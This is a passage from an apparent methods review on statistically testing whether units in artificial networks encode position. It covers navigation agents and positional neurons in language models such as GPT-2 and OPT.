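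The bias can also distort comparisons over training. The mice ran fewer laps in the early sessions, which inflated their early scores. With only a few minutes of data per session, the increase in information over days was clear only after correction.

### Predicting activations on new trajectories

Held-out evaluation tests a map on data that played no part in making it. Researchers randomly assign half of the trajectories to a training set and build the activation map from them. They then use the map to predict the unit's activation at every step of the other half. The predictive R² is

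1 − Σ(*a* − *R*(*b*))² ÷ Σ(*a* − *m*)²

where *a* is an activation from the test half, *R*(*b*) is the training map's value for the agent's current bin, and *m* is the unit's mean activation in the training half. A value of zero means that the map predicts no better than this constant.

The split has to be between whole trajectories. If researchers assigned individual time steps at random, neighbouring steps from the same visit would end up in both halves, and a unit whose activity changes slowly would seem predictable even if it had no spatial tuning.

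In the example with 5,000 steps and 900 squares, the training half has 2,500 steps, or about 2.8 per square. If the samples are independent and evenly spread, an untuned unit gets a predictive R² of about −0.36, because chance variations in the map make its predictions worse than the constant. A unit with a true ratio of 0.5 gets 0.32, or 0.48 with 100 larger bins that capture its tuning equally well. Unlike the raw ratio, predictive R² falls when bins are too small for the amount of data, so it can help researchers choose the bin size.

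Researchers can also correlate the maps from the two halves, as Long and Zhang did. With 900 squares, the expected correlation is about 0.74 for the unit with a true ratio of 0.5 and zero for an untuned unit. Smoothing makes the correlation less reliable. Two maps of smoothed noise with only five or six independent values each can easily have a correlation of 0.5 by chance, so this test also requires shifted data.

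A high map correlation means that the pattern is repeatable, but it may still be very weak. With a million independent samples, ten equally visited bins and a true ratio of 0.001, the two maps would have a correlation of about 0.98, but the predictive R² would be about 0.001. Reporting both values shows how repeatable the pattern is and how strong it is.

If tuning changes during the recording, the result depends on how researchers divide the data. Grijseels and colleagues found that many cells failed a stability test because the cells' fields had moved between the first and second halves of the session. They suggest comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered runs instead. Freezing a network's weights removes one cause of such changes, but tuning can still drift in a recurrent network that runs without a reset.

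### Selecting and describing units on the same data

Choosing the highest-scoring units and then reporting their scores from the same recording exaggerates their tuning. Suppose 1,000 units all have a true variance ratio of 0.10, and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top ten will average about 0.23, only because their errors were large and positive. On a new recording, they would average about 0.10. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), this kind of circular analysis helped inflate correlations between brain activity and behaviour, as Vul and colleagues reported in 2009.

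Plots can be circular in the same way. Researchers often stack the maps of many units along a corridor and sort them by peak location, so that the fields form a diagonal band. Maps of pure noise will also form a diagonal, because every map has a peak somewhere. If researchers set the order using one half of the data and plot the maps from the other half, only real fields will line up.

Harris warns that data used to choose the measure of association should not be used to test its significance. If researchers try five bin sizes, three smoothing widths and two scores, and keep the combination that gives the largest number of significant units, they need new data to test that combination. With an artificial network, they can record more trajectories.

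### False positives among 100,000 units

With a significance threshold of 1%, about one in every hundred untuned units will pass the test. That may be tolerable for a small recurrent layer of 64 units, but a search across a language model's layers could include 100,000 untuned units, which would produce about 1,000 false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. It correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether 300 sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. Several correlations pass the usual 5% threshold, although the network is untrained. A correction for the number of tests would remove them.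 The paper describes as a harder problem effects that exceed chance but are no larger than in a network with random weights, and it proposes such networks as a comparison.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100,000 units, keeping the chance of any false positive below 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.0000005 for each unit. A shuffle test needs at least about two million shuffles per unit to produce a p-value that small.

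The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the units it accepts. Researchers rank all *M* p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than 0.05*k*/*M*, and accept the first *k* units. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. Among 100,000 units, the procedure can therefore accept any only if about 2,000 of them score higher than all their shuffles. About 100 untuned units would do so by chance, which is 5% of 2,000.

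Neither correction helps if the p-values are wrong. If researchers shuffle individual samples, thousands of slow units may have scores far above all their shuffles, and a stricter threshold will not remove them.

### Significant but negligible

With enough data, the opposite problem arises, because even a tiny dependence on position becomes significant. The usual test of whether bin means differ, analysis of variance (ANOVA), uses the statistic

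*F* = [η² ÷ (*K* − 1)] ÷ [(1 − η²) ÷ (*N* − *K*)]

For a million samples, ten bins and a variance ratio of 0.001, *F* is (0.001 ÷ 9) ÷ (0.999 ÷ 999,990), or about 111. This is far above the 2.4 needed for significance at the 1% level, so chance is not a credible explanation. But knowing the position reduces the standard deviation of the prediction errors by only 0.05%, so for most purposes the unit does not depend on position.

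The calculation again assumes independent samples. If the million time steps were equivalent to only 10,000 independent samples, *F* would be about 1.1, which is close to its average for untuned units. When *K* and *N* are fixed, *F* always rises with η², so a shuffle test gives the same p-value for either.

Some researchers express a score as the number of standard deviations above the average of its shuffles. Sheintuch and colleagues found that this number grows with the length of the recording and the activity of the cell, so it doesn't measure tuning strength alone. The share of cells that passed their significance test also rose with the amount of data. A comparison between two networks therefore needs equally long recordings, and preferably units with similar activity.

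A minimum score can exclude units whose selectivity is statistically significant but negligible. The study of flying bats requires a cell's spatial information to exceed that of 99% of its shuffles and to be greater than 0.25 bits per spike. A comparable rule for a variance ratio would test every unit for significance and set a minimum for its adjusted or held-out ratio.

### Reporting the whole distribution

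Any such minimum is partly arbitrary, and changing it can greatly change how many cells pass. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* found that 10.1% of the cells in its human recordings had more than 0.25 bits of spatial information per spike, but only 0.34% had more than 0.5. Both cut-offs are common in rodent research.

Significance tests again disagreed about which cells were spatially selective. When spatial information and the ANOVA statistic were each compared with shifted data, 12.1% of the human cells passed both tests and a further 5.4% passed only one. But only about 1% both had spatial information above the fixed cut-off of 0.25 bits and passed the ANOVA test. Simulations in the same paper help explain the disagreement. When a simulated cell's field was absent on more runs, its *F* value fell steeply while its spatial information hardly changed.

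Results from fixed cut-offs also depend on how researchers draw the maps. Smaller bins raised spatial information and lowered *F*, while smoothing did the reverse. The shuffle tests were less sensitive to these choices because the shifted data go through the same binning and smoothing as the real data.

The percentage of units counted as "spatial" depends on the threshold, so it is better to plot a histogram of all units' scores over a histogram of their shifted scores than to report one percentage. For example, suppose that out of 1,000 units, 700 have an adjusted ratio below 0.02, 200 between 0.02 and 0.1, 80 between 0.1 and 0.3, and 20 above 0.3. Then 30% of the layer is "spatial" at a threshold of 0.02, 10% at 0.1, and 2% at 0.3.

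The full distribution can also show differences that a percentage misses. In the cross-species comparison, *F* values ranged from 0.14 to about 400 for rats and from 0.43 to 3.12 for humans. The two distributions overlapped at the low end, but no recorded human cell was as strongly tuned as the rats' most strongly tuned cells.

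## Separating position from heading, view, route and time

A unit can pass every test against chance without responding to position. Suppose a unit outputs 1 whenever the agent faces east and 0 whenever it faces west. The agent spends half its time at place A, where it faces east 90% of the time, and half at place B, where it faces east 10% of the time. The unit averages 0.9 at A and 0.1 at B, so its activation map makes it look strongly selective for A. The overall mean is 0.5, the between-position variance is 0.4² = 0.16, and the total variance is 0.25. Position therefore explains 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 64%, of the unit's variance.

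But at both places, the unit outputs 1 when the agent faces east and 0 when it faces west. With heading held fixed, its output doesn't change with position. A shuffle test can't reveal this, because activation and position really are correlated. Held-out trajectories can't either, because the correlation reappears whenever the agent moves in the same way.

### Holding heading fixed

The most direct remedy is balanced sampling, which makes every heading equally common at every place. If the recording has 1,000 samples at each place, A has 900 facing east and 100 facing west, and B has the reverse. Keeping 100 samples of each combination of place and heading gives the unit a mean of 0.5 at both places and a variance ratio of zero, but discards 1,600 of the 2,000 samples. Researchers can also keep all 2,000 and give more weight to the rare combinations, which makes the averages about as precise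 as they would be with 720 equally weighted samples.

In a simulation, researchers can also put the agent at every place in every heading. In an earlier paper, *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu and Borisyuk point out that position and facing direction together fully describe the state of their environment. If the room doesn't change and the network has no memory, testing every combination of place and heading covers every possible input. With a recurrent network, researchers also need to balance the routes by which the agent arrives. Reweighting the data can't make up for combinations that never occur, for instance if the agent always faces east at A and west at B.

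Another remedy is to draw a separate map for each heading. The heading unit then has two flat maps, with an activation of 1 everywhere in one and 0 everywhere in the other. A unit with mixed selectivity might have a clear field in the east map and none in the west map.

Hockeimer, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging place field repetition to understand positional versus nonpositional inputs*, drew such maps for rats in a maze of 17 alleys laid out like city blocks. They sorted passes through each alley by direction of travel and excluded those on which the rat turned around or received a reward. A rat may run close to one wall before a turn and so cross a different part of the field. To correct for this, they divided the firing rate on each pass by the cell's average rate along the same path. Of 310 fields or parts of fields, 93 differed significantly between the two directions. One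 cell had a field that was active when the rat ran south, another that was more active when it ran north, and a third that showed no difference. A single heading score for the whole cell could have hidden these differences by averaging them. A reviewer asked whether uneven sampling of directions had affected the results. Hockeimer and colleagues had required at least two passes in each direction, which is a low minimum.

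Maps can be split by action in the same way. A unit that promotes left turns will be most active at the corners where the agent turns left, and separate maps for each action would show this. The available actions can also affect what a network learns. In *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022) trained agents to reach either a fixed location or a visible cue. They concluded that the task and the available actions drive whether a network represents space relative to the environment or relative to the agent.

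Splitting a recording by four headings leaves about a quarter of the samples for each map, whereas regression uses all of them. Researchers fit a model that predicts activation from heading alone, add position, and measure how much the prediction improves, preferably on held-out trajectories. *The cerebellum promotes sequential foraging strategies* describes a model of this kind for place cells, with bins of 5 cm for position, 20 degrees for direction and 5 cm per second for speed. The model excludes places that the animal visited on fewer than three trials. Its effects multiply, so a preferred direction might double a cell's firing rate everywhere. Ordinary regression, in which effects add, is easier to use for units with negative activations.

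If a rat mostly runs east early in a session and west later, a slow drift in firing can look like a preference for one direction. Hockeimer and colleagues therefore included time in the model before adding direction. Adding direction significantly improved the fit for 103 of 297 fields (35%). When they shuffled the direction labels, an average of 14.8% of fields still met the same criterion, so some of the 103 are probably false positives.

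### Unique and shared variance

Let R²(P) be the share of a unit's variance explained by position alone, R²(H) the share explained by heading alone, and R²(P,H) the share explained by both together. With the formulas in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, this gives

unique to position = R²(P,H) − R²(H)

unique to heading = R²(P,H) − R²(P)

shared = R²(P) + R²(H) − R²(P,H)

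For five units in the same two-place recording, let *p* be 1 at A and 0 at B, and let *h* be 1 when the agent faces east and 0 when it faces west. The model with both variables has a separate constant for each combination of place and heading.

| Unit's output | R²(P) | R²(H) | R²(P,H) | Unique to position | Unique to heading | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 0.64 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
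| *p* | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 |
| *p* × *h* | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| *p* + *h* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| *p* − *h* | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

The heading unit, the position unit and the unit that is active only at A facing east (the *p* × *h* unit) all have a shared variance of 0.64. This variance comes entirely from heading in the heading unit, entirely from position in the position unit, and from the combination of the two in the *p* × *h* unit. The shared figure alone therefore can't be attributed to either variable. The variance unique to each variable also depends on the model. A model that only adds an effect of position to an effect of heading explains 91% of the *p* × *h* unit's variance and reduces the share unique to position from 0.18 to 0.09.

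Unique variance can also mislead if researchers leave out the variable a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to how much of a window the agent can see. The window fills the view at A facing east, is half visible at A facing west and at B facing east, and is out of sight at B facing west. Apart from scale, this unit's activations are identical to those of the *p* + *h* unit. The regression would attribute 0.10 each to position and heading, although the unit responds only to the window. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* notes that even large datasets cannot reduce correlations between features. More hours of data from the same room, with the same movement habits, would shrink the error bars but leave the result unchanged.

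Models can explain much of the same variance even when their features are only weakly correlated. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* compares three explanations of brain responses to photographs: the strength of patterns at different scales and orientations, the distance of the scene, and the kinds of objects in it. In three brain areas that respond to scenes, most of the variance explained by any one model was shared by all three. Features from different models had an average correlation of only 0.11, but those that drove the responses tended to be more strongly correlated. For example, "sky" and "distant" had a correlation of 0.39. Correlations between features made an early visual area appear to respond to fruit and vegetables. The paper describes a real response to them as unlikely, and only the pattern-strength model explained any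 unique variance in that area.

The *p* − *h* unit has the opposite problem. The agent usually faces east at A and west at B, so the effects of position and heading mostly cancel. Each variable alone explains only 10% of the variance, but together they explain all of it. Their unique shares therefore add up to 180%, which makes the shared variance negative. Statisticians call this suppression, and *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that it can make unique variance look too large.

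Still, a large unique share is good evidence against a specific rival explanation. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, the movements of a ball on a screen were correlated with those of the monkey's eyes and hand, but the ball made a strong unique contribution. *Mouse entorhinal cortex encodes a diverse repertoire of self-motion signals* removes one variable at a time from a full model and refits it. Removing body position reduced prediction accuracy most, followed by removing head direction.

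### The shortcut maze

An agent's route is harder to hold fixed than its heading. Liu and Borisyuk studied routes in a square maze 300 units wide, with a corridor along the top and an invisible goal at the corridor's right-hand end. The agent starts below the corridor at a random position and heading. It can always take a long route to the corridor's entrance. In some episodes, it can also take a shortcut through a gap in the middle of the corridor's long wall. In the others, a pink wall closes the gap. All other walls are white, so opening the shortcut also removes the main landmark.

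The agent has 12 lines of sight, which give the distance and colour of the nearest walls. At each step, it can turn by about 11 degrees, move forward by 10 units or stay where it is. Liu and Borisyuk trained agents with different chances of an open shortcut, from 10% to 80%, and continued training each one for six million steps after it began to reach the goal regularly.

All the agents soon became efficient at taking the long way round. Over the same period, the maps of the 64 recurrent units became more consistent from one place to the next, as measured by mean local variance, and this consistency then levelled off. The agents kept getting better at using the shortcut long after that. By the end, agents trained with an open shortcut in 10% of episodes took it about half the time, and those trained with 30% or more took it nearly always.

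Liu and Borisyuk infer that consistent spatial activity is necessary for basic navigation but not sufficient for advanced strategies. The timing supports the claim that it is not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because the maps come from each agent's own routes. An untrained agent turns at random, while a trained one tends to face the same way each time it passes a given spot. A heading unit's map would therefore become more consistent as soon as the agent's routes became regular, even if the unit had not changed.

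To find out what was still developing, Liu and Borisyuk compared whole patterns of activation across the 64 units. They divided the steps at which the agent was still below the corridor into two groups, by whether it went on to take the shortcut or the entrance. The two groups covered many of the same positions. They matched each pattern in the smaller group with a different one in the larger group to minimize the total distance between matched patterns. The score is the average distance between matched patterns divided by the largest distance between any two patterns in the recording. It rose steadily during training, and agents with higher scores took the shortcut more often.

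### Replaying one agent's actions

A change in behaviour could explain the rising score. Early in training, an agent often misses an open shortcut, so both groups contain episodes in which the gap is open. A fully trained agent takes the shortcut whenever it can, so the pink wall is visible only in the group of episodes where the agent heads for the entrance. The two groups would then differ more because the agent sees different things in each, even if the network still responded to each input in the same way.

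Liu and Borisyuk found several reasons to reject this explanation. In agents trained with an 80% chance of an open shortcut, the score kept rising after about two million steps, when the agents were already taking the shortcut about 90% of the time. It also rose when the analysis included only episodes with an open shortcut, which have no pink wall.

In the most direct check, Liu and Borisyuk made every agent repeat the actions of one agent, which took the shortcut about 60% of the time, and recorded their activations. The maze is deterministic, so the same starting point and actions always produce the same positions and views. The score still rose with training, so the networks themselves had changed. The differences between agents trained with different chances of an open shortcut shrank or disappeared in these checks, so behaviour had probably accounted for part of the original result.

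Prescribed trajectories keep behaviour the same across training stages, but the two routes still differ. An agent going to the gap tends to face a different direction and see different walls from one going to the entrance, so a network that became more sensitive to heading would also separate the groups. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that the networks encode the planned trajectory rather than the agent's current location. During the replay, however, the actions came from another agent, and the recorded network might have chosen a different route. Comparing only samples with the same position, heading and visible walls would be a stronger test of planning.

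Replay can also hide real effects. Liu and Borisyuk noticed that controlling the inputs can weaken representations or make researchers miss some entirely, because the network learned them while following its own policy. They recommend analysing recordings made with controlled inputs and recordings made while the network follows its own policy.

### One start and two return arms

In mazes with fixed routes, place, route and time are even harder to separate. In Jude and Hennig's T-shaped maze from 2020, the agent runs up a central stem and, halfway up, hears a tone that indicates left or right. It turns at the top and returns to the start along a side arm, where the rewards are. After training, 163 of the 380 units had a place field at the start. Of these, 97 (59.5%) fired there only for rewards on one particular return arm.

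Jude and Hennig compare these units to place cells in rats that encode an intended destination. But the rewarded side is random and the agent hears the tone only after leaving the start, so the network has no information at the beginning of a run about which arm will be rewarded. The recorded runs also end at the start, so the units may instead reflect the arm from which the agent has just returned.

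Jude and Hennig also calculated a turn index for each unit, (right − left) ÷ (right + left), from its mean activations on the upper part of the stem before right and left turns. This holds position roughly fixed. They used a similar index to compare activations at the tone point and the choice point, and more units had extreme values on this index than on the turn index. They interpret this as selectivity for the phase of the task. However, the two points are different places, so an ordinary place field at either one would also produce an extreme value.

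Time is a further confound, because on a direct run the agent reaches each place after a fixed number of steps. A unit that only counted steps would have a perfect place field. Jude and Hennig separated place from time by stopping the agent at the top of the stem and repeating the same input. A decoder trained to predict the agent's next location then placed the agent farther and farther along the arm indicated by the tone, and back at the start 17 steps after the stop. After training on rewards, the decoded location also jumped to the other arm. Setting the visual input to zero during the stop gave similar results.

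If the units had responded only to the current place or view, their activations would have stayed constant. The network can't have relied on counting steps alone either, since it failed to learn the task when the tone was its only input.

*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) maps units by path as well as by place. Its maze is a branching tree with 127 nodes. The researchers averaged each unit's activation at every node, and its absolute activation for each move between neighbouring nodes on selected paths. Entering a dead end and leaving it are different moves between the same two nodes, so the map of moves can distinguish a unit that responds to the place from one that responds to the direction of travel. Different units peaked at different moves, both in the recurrent layer and in the 16-unit layer that predicts the result of the next action.

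The paper also tests whether similar activation patterns in the prediction layer belong to moves in the same direction, either towards the root of the tree or away from it. This grouping was more consistent in agents that explored more. Some grouping by direction is expected because the layer receives the intended action as an input, and "back" always leads towards the root while "left" and "right" lead away from it. Reward-driven agents receive this input too, so it doesn't explain the difference between agents. But each agent's patterns came from its own trajectories, which may account for some of the difference. Replaying the same paths through all the networks would show how much remains.

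### Changing the surroundings

In an unchanging room, the agent's position and heading determine what it sees, so a recording made there cannot fully separate a response to a place from a response to a view. Changing the room or how the agent moves can separate them. In the table, a position code is a unit that responds to a place in the room, a view code is a unit that responds to what the agent currently sees, and a time code is a unit that becomes active a fixed number of steps after an episode starts.

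| Test | Position code | View code | Time code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the agent on the spot | No change | Changes with the view | Depends only on the steps that pass |
| Move one landmark of several | Little change | Field moves to where the landmark looks the same | No change |
| Remove visual input | Field can persist if the network tracks movement | Field disappears | No change |
| Add a visually identical room | Can differ between the rooms | Same field in both | Depends on when the agent enters |
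| Reach the same place by a longer route | Same field | Same field if the agent faces the same way | Active before the agent arrives |
| Move at half speed | Same field | Same field | Field is half as far along the route |
| Stop the agent | Stays constant | Stays constant | Keeps changing |

Researchers should move landmarks separately, because if they rotate every landmark together, a unit that computes the agent's position from them will rotate its field just as a view unit would. O'Keefe's place cells followed distant landmarks but kept firing after he removed the landmarks, which a simple response to the view would not explain.

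Liu and Borisyuk measured the effect of the pink wall by comparing each unit's map from closed episodes with its map from open ones. In most agents, the units' sensitivity to the wall dipped early in training and later rose along with shortcut use. However, an open gap also changes the agent's routes and therefore its headings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the landmark. Painting the closed wall white would change the view without opening a new route. The units most sensitive to the wall also separated the two routes more strongly than other units did, even in episodes without a pink wall, which suggests that they didn't only detect the wall.

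Removing visual input by setting it to zero can give misleading results, because zero may be a meaningful value. In Liu and Borisyuk's maze, a distance of zero would mean that the agent was touching a wall. If a field disappears after such a change, the reason may just be that the network never received that kind of input in training. This test is better suited to networks trained with some inputs masked, such as Wang and colleagues' model of the hippocampus.

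Tests in new rooms are similarly hard to interpret. A unit that responds to a red wall should do so in any room, but it isn't obvious where a unit that codes position should respond in an unfamiliar one. If a unit loses its field there, that doesn't show that it ignored position in the old room. Tests in identical rooms are easier to interpret. In *Place Field Repetition and Purely Local Remapping in a Multicompartment Environment*, Spiers, Hayman and colleagues (2013) recorded place cells from rats in four connected compartments to find out whether the cells could use the animal's own movements to tell visually identical spaces apart. Fields repeated from one compartment to another, and changes to part of the environment altered the firing only locally, so these cells evidently depended heavily on local surroundings.

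A cell with fields in several places can still respond differently in each. Many of the cells that Hockeimer and colleagues recorded had fields in several alleys with the same orientation, and a reviewer asked whether similar views could be the reason. But a cell's direction preferences in different alleys were unrelated, so its firing still differed between places that looked alike.

Changing the agent's speed is a useful test for units that respond to the time since a landmark came into view, such as those in the built-in chains of *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*. If the agent always passes a landmark at 10 cm per step, a unit that becomes active 16 steps later will have a field starting 160 cm past the landmark. At half that speed, the field should start 80 cm past it.

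## Units that respond to position in a text

In a language model, a token's position is easier to sample than an agent's location. Every text of 1,024 tokens covers each position from 1 to 1,024 once, so occupancy is even. The samples at any one position come from different texts. The activation map is a curve over token positions. However, a token at position 500 normally has 499 tokens before it, so position is hard to separate from the amount of text the model has processed.

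### How position enters a transformer

Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention heads. For the current token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each token it can draw on, a list called a key. It multiplies the query and each key entry by entry, adds up the products to get a score for each token, and turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Its output is a weighted average of information from those tokens. None of these steps depends on word order, so without added information about position, "dog" would get the same output in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

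GPT-2 and many other early models represent position with learned vectors. Training produces one vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. The model adds it to the vector that represents the word, so a unit's input is roughly the sum of a word part and a position part. If the unit's weights line up with the position vectors but not with the word vectors, its activation depends on the position and not on the words. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found that the two kinds of vectors are nearly perpendicular in GPT-2 Small, so a unit can respond to position with little interference from words.

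Rotary encoding rotates the queries and keys instead of adding anything to the word's representation. It groups their entries into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's index. As *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the positions of two tokens then affect the product of a query and a key only through the distance between them. Suppose both arrows initially point the same way, have length 1, and turn by 0.1 radians per token. The product is cos(0.3), or about 0.955, for tokens 5 and 8, and it is the same for tokens 505 and 508. Most recent language models use this method or a variant of it.

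The causal mask also provides information about position. It restricts each token to itself and earlier tokens, so the token at position *n* can attend to *n* tokens. Suppose a head attends equally to all of them and collects a value of 1 from a special start token and 0 from every other token. Its output at position *n* is 1/*n*. A unit that subtracts this output from 0.01 and sets negative results to zero will be inactive for the first 100 tokens and active afterwards, even without a position vector. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites a proof that models with a causal mask can pick up absolute position without position encoding.

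### Positional neurons in the OPT models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for units that respond to position in OPT, a family of publicly available models with learned position vectors. The models ranged from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They examined units in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has mixed in information from other tokens. These units output either zero or a positive number, so each is either off or on at every token.

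The texts were Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, all 2,048 tokens long. If *f*(*i*) is the share of texts in which a unit is on at position *i*, *f* its average over all positions, and *T* the number of positions, the score is

(1/*T*) Σ [*f*(*i*) log(*f*(*i*) ÷ *f*) + (1 − *f*(*i*)) log((1 − *f*(*i*)) ÷ (1 − *f*))]

The score is the mutual information between position and a unit's on/off state. With base-2 logarithms, a unit that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores 1 bit, the maximum. A unit counted as positional if it scored above 0.05 bits. A unit is unlikely to score that high by chance, since with a million tokens, or about 490 per position, a unit whose state doesn't depend on position would average roughly 0.0015 bits.

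Voita and colleagues sorted the positional units by the shape of their curves. Oscillatory units switch on and off repeatedly along the text. Others are always on in one stretch and always off in another, typically switching only once. A third group reaches only one extreme. For example, a unit may always be off early in the text but only sometimes on later. The remaining units depend strongly on position but are never reliably on or off over any stretch. The clearest curves were the same for encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and code, which is good evidence that the words did not cause them.

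Ten strongly oscillatory units in the second layer of the smallest model had similar curves, each shifted relative to the others. Together they covered all 2,048 positions, and none was redundant. Ten on/off units can produce at most 1,024 combinations, so they cannot identify every position. If their curves repeat regularly, they also can't distinguish one cycle from the next. Units that switch only once could supply the missing information, and the researchers argue that the two kinds together let the model determine a token's position fairly accurately.

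Oscillatory units were the most common positional type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, units with both extremes also disappeared, and units with one extreme became more common. Voita and colleagues conclude that stronger models tend to rely less on absolute position. Their test supports only the narrower claim that individual units in larger models mark positions less precisely. It would miss position information spread thinly over many units, and any always-on unit that outputs 1 early in the text and 5 later.

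To test whether the position vectors were necessary, the researchers trained two new 125-million-parameter models, one with position vectors and one without. Both developed strong positional units, but only the model with the vectors developed oscillatory ones. The causal mask may explain the difference. In the earlier example, the attention head's output of 1/*n* changes by only about one millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001. Such an output can distinguish early positions from late ones, but it is a poor basis for a unit that must switch at many exact positions. Even with position vectors, oscillatory units were absent after 150,000 training batches and present after 300,000.

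### The same kinds of units in separately trained models

Positional units recur across training runs. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each unit, they found the unit in each other model whose activations correlated best with its own over 100 million tokens. From that correlation, they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of a layer's units. They called a unit universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5. In one medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.27%) met this criterion, compared with 4.16% in the small model.

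Universal units fell into a few families. The most common responded to a single word or part of a word, and others to grammar, topics or position. Gurnee and colleagues followed the OPT procedure for the positional family, but GPT-2's units use the GELU function and are almost never exactly zero, so "on" has to mean something like "above zero". They found a similar variety of curves, concentrated in the first three layers. They also plotted the mean activation at each position with a band for the standard deviation, which shows the shape of the tuning and its reliability.

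Gurnee and colleagues found these units puzzling, because the model could have stored any fixed function of position directly in its position vectors, with less variation, and they don't settle what the units are for. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied five small GPT-2 models and found that setting a layer's universal units to zero disrupted predictions most in the first layer. Some of those units may be positional, but the researchers zeroed each layer's universal units together, so the disruption could equally come from units that respond to words.

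### Models with rotary encodings

In a rotary model, a token's initial representation contains no information about its position. Adding 500 to every token's position number rotates the query and key vectors further but leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so all activations stay the same apart from rounding errors. Any dependence on absolute position must therefore come from the beginning of the text, for example through the causal mask or the distance to the start token.

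This makes finely tuned position units less likely in rotary models. Song and Zhong's results support this, since position accounted for much less of the spread in Llama 2, a rotary model, than in GPT-2. The two models also differ in size and training data, so rotary encoding may not be the only cause. Rotary models could still have units that distinguish early tokens from late ones, as the OPT-style model without position vectors did, but they also have information about distances that it lacked.

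Gibson avoided rotary models because position and content are harder to separate in them. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, he split each head's attention into a part that depends on the words and a "positional kernel", the attention each position would receive if all tokens were identical. Some heads favoured nearby tokens, some spread their attention almost evenly, and some gave gradually less weight to more distant tokens. These patterns mostly moved with the current token, so attention in this layer depends largely on distance, even though the model uses absolute position vectors. Recombining the two parts typically misplaced only about 5% of the attention in the six heads he studied most closely.

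The same split can fail with rotary encoding. A head might weight "cat" more than "dog" at one distance and less at another, so no single positional kernel would describe it. Gibson took a preliminary look at Pythia, a family of models that rotate only a quarter of each query and key, and could not rule this out. The same head might therefore perform different functions at different positions. A unit that receives the head's output could then respond to position for some words but not others, and a curve averaged over all words would partly hide this mixed selectivity.

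### One token can produce a high score

Suppose a unit outputs 100 at the first of 1,024 positions and 0 elsewhere, with noise of standard deviation 1 throughout. The first position accounts for a share of 1/1,024 of the samples, so the between-position variance is

100² × (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 9.76

The within-position variance is 1, and the variance ratio is 9.76 ÷ 10.76, or 0.91. Yet the unit does not distinguish the other 1,023 positions from one another. On average, knowing whether it is at 100 or near 0 provides only 0.011 of the 10 bits needed to identify one of 1,024 positions.

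The variance ratio also depends on the length of the texts. The same unit would score 0.99 on texts of 128 tokens and 0.83 on texts of 2,048. The OPT score is much less vulnerable because it depends on how often a unit is on, not on how strongly it activates. A unit that is on only at the first of 2,048 tokens scores 0.006 bits, below the cut-off of 0.05.

Units that respond to position are common. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 that respond to the start-of-text token. They suggest that many attention heads use this token to keep their output small. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, but a head that puts all its weight on the start token adds very little to the residual stream. In their medium-sized model, the typical head's output for the start token was about one-nineteenth of its average output for other tokens.

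The first token can also distort correlations between units. If two units in different models both output 100 on the first token and independent noise everywhere else, their correlation is 0.91. Gurnee and colleagues left start tokens out of their correlations. Voita and colleagues also excluded them when searching for units that detect particular words, because the start token caused most of the activations of many units.

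The simplest remedy is to recompute the ratio without the first token. The table shows the result for four units, all with noise of standard deviation 1.

| Mean activation along the text | Ratio, all positions | Ratio without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at the first token, 0 elsewhere | 0.91 | 0 |
| 100 at the first token, then a steady rise from 0 to 4 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Steady rise from 0 to 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
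| 0 in the first half, 4 in the second | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The ordinary ratio ranks the unit that only marks the start above the two that distinguish early from late tokens without a peak at the start. It also can't separate the start-only unit from the one that both marks the start and distinguishes early from late tokens.

Dropping only the first token may not be enough, because some OPT units were active only at the first few positions. Researchers can drop the first 1, 4, 16 and 64 tokens in turn and check when the ratio stops changing. Plotting the whole curve is better still, preferably with a logarithmic position axis so that the first few tokens don't shrink to a single line at the edge. Researchers should report the response at the start of the text as a separate result, because it may still matter.

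A unit that responds at position 1 may also be responding to the start token, because the same token always appears there. Removing the token shows whether the unit responds to an ordinary word in first place, and inserting it in the middle of a text shows whether the unit responds to the token wherever it occurs.

### Documents open differently from how they continue

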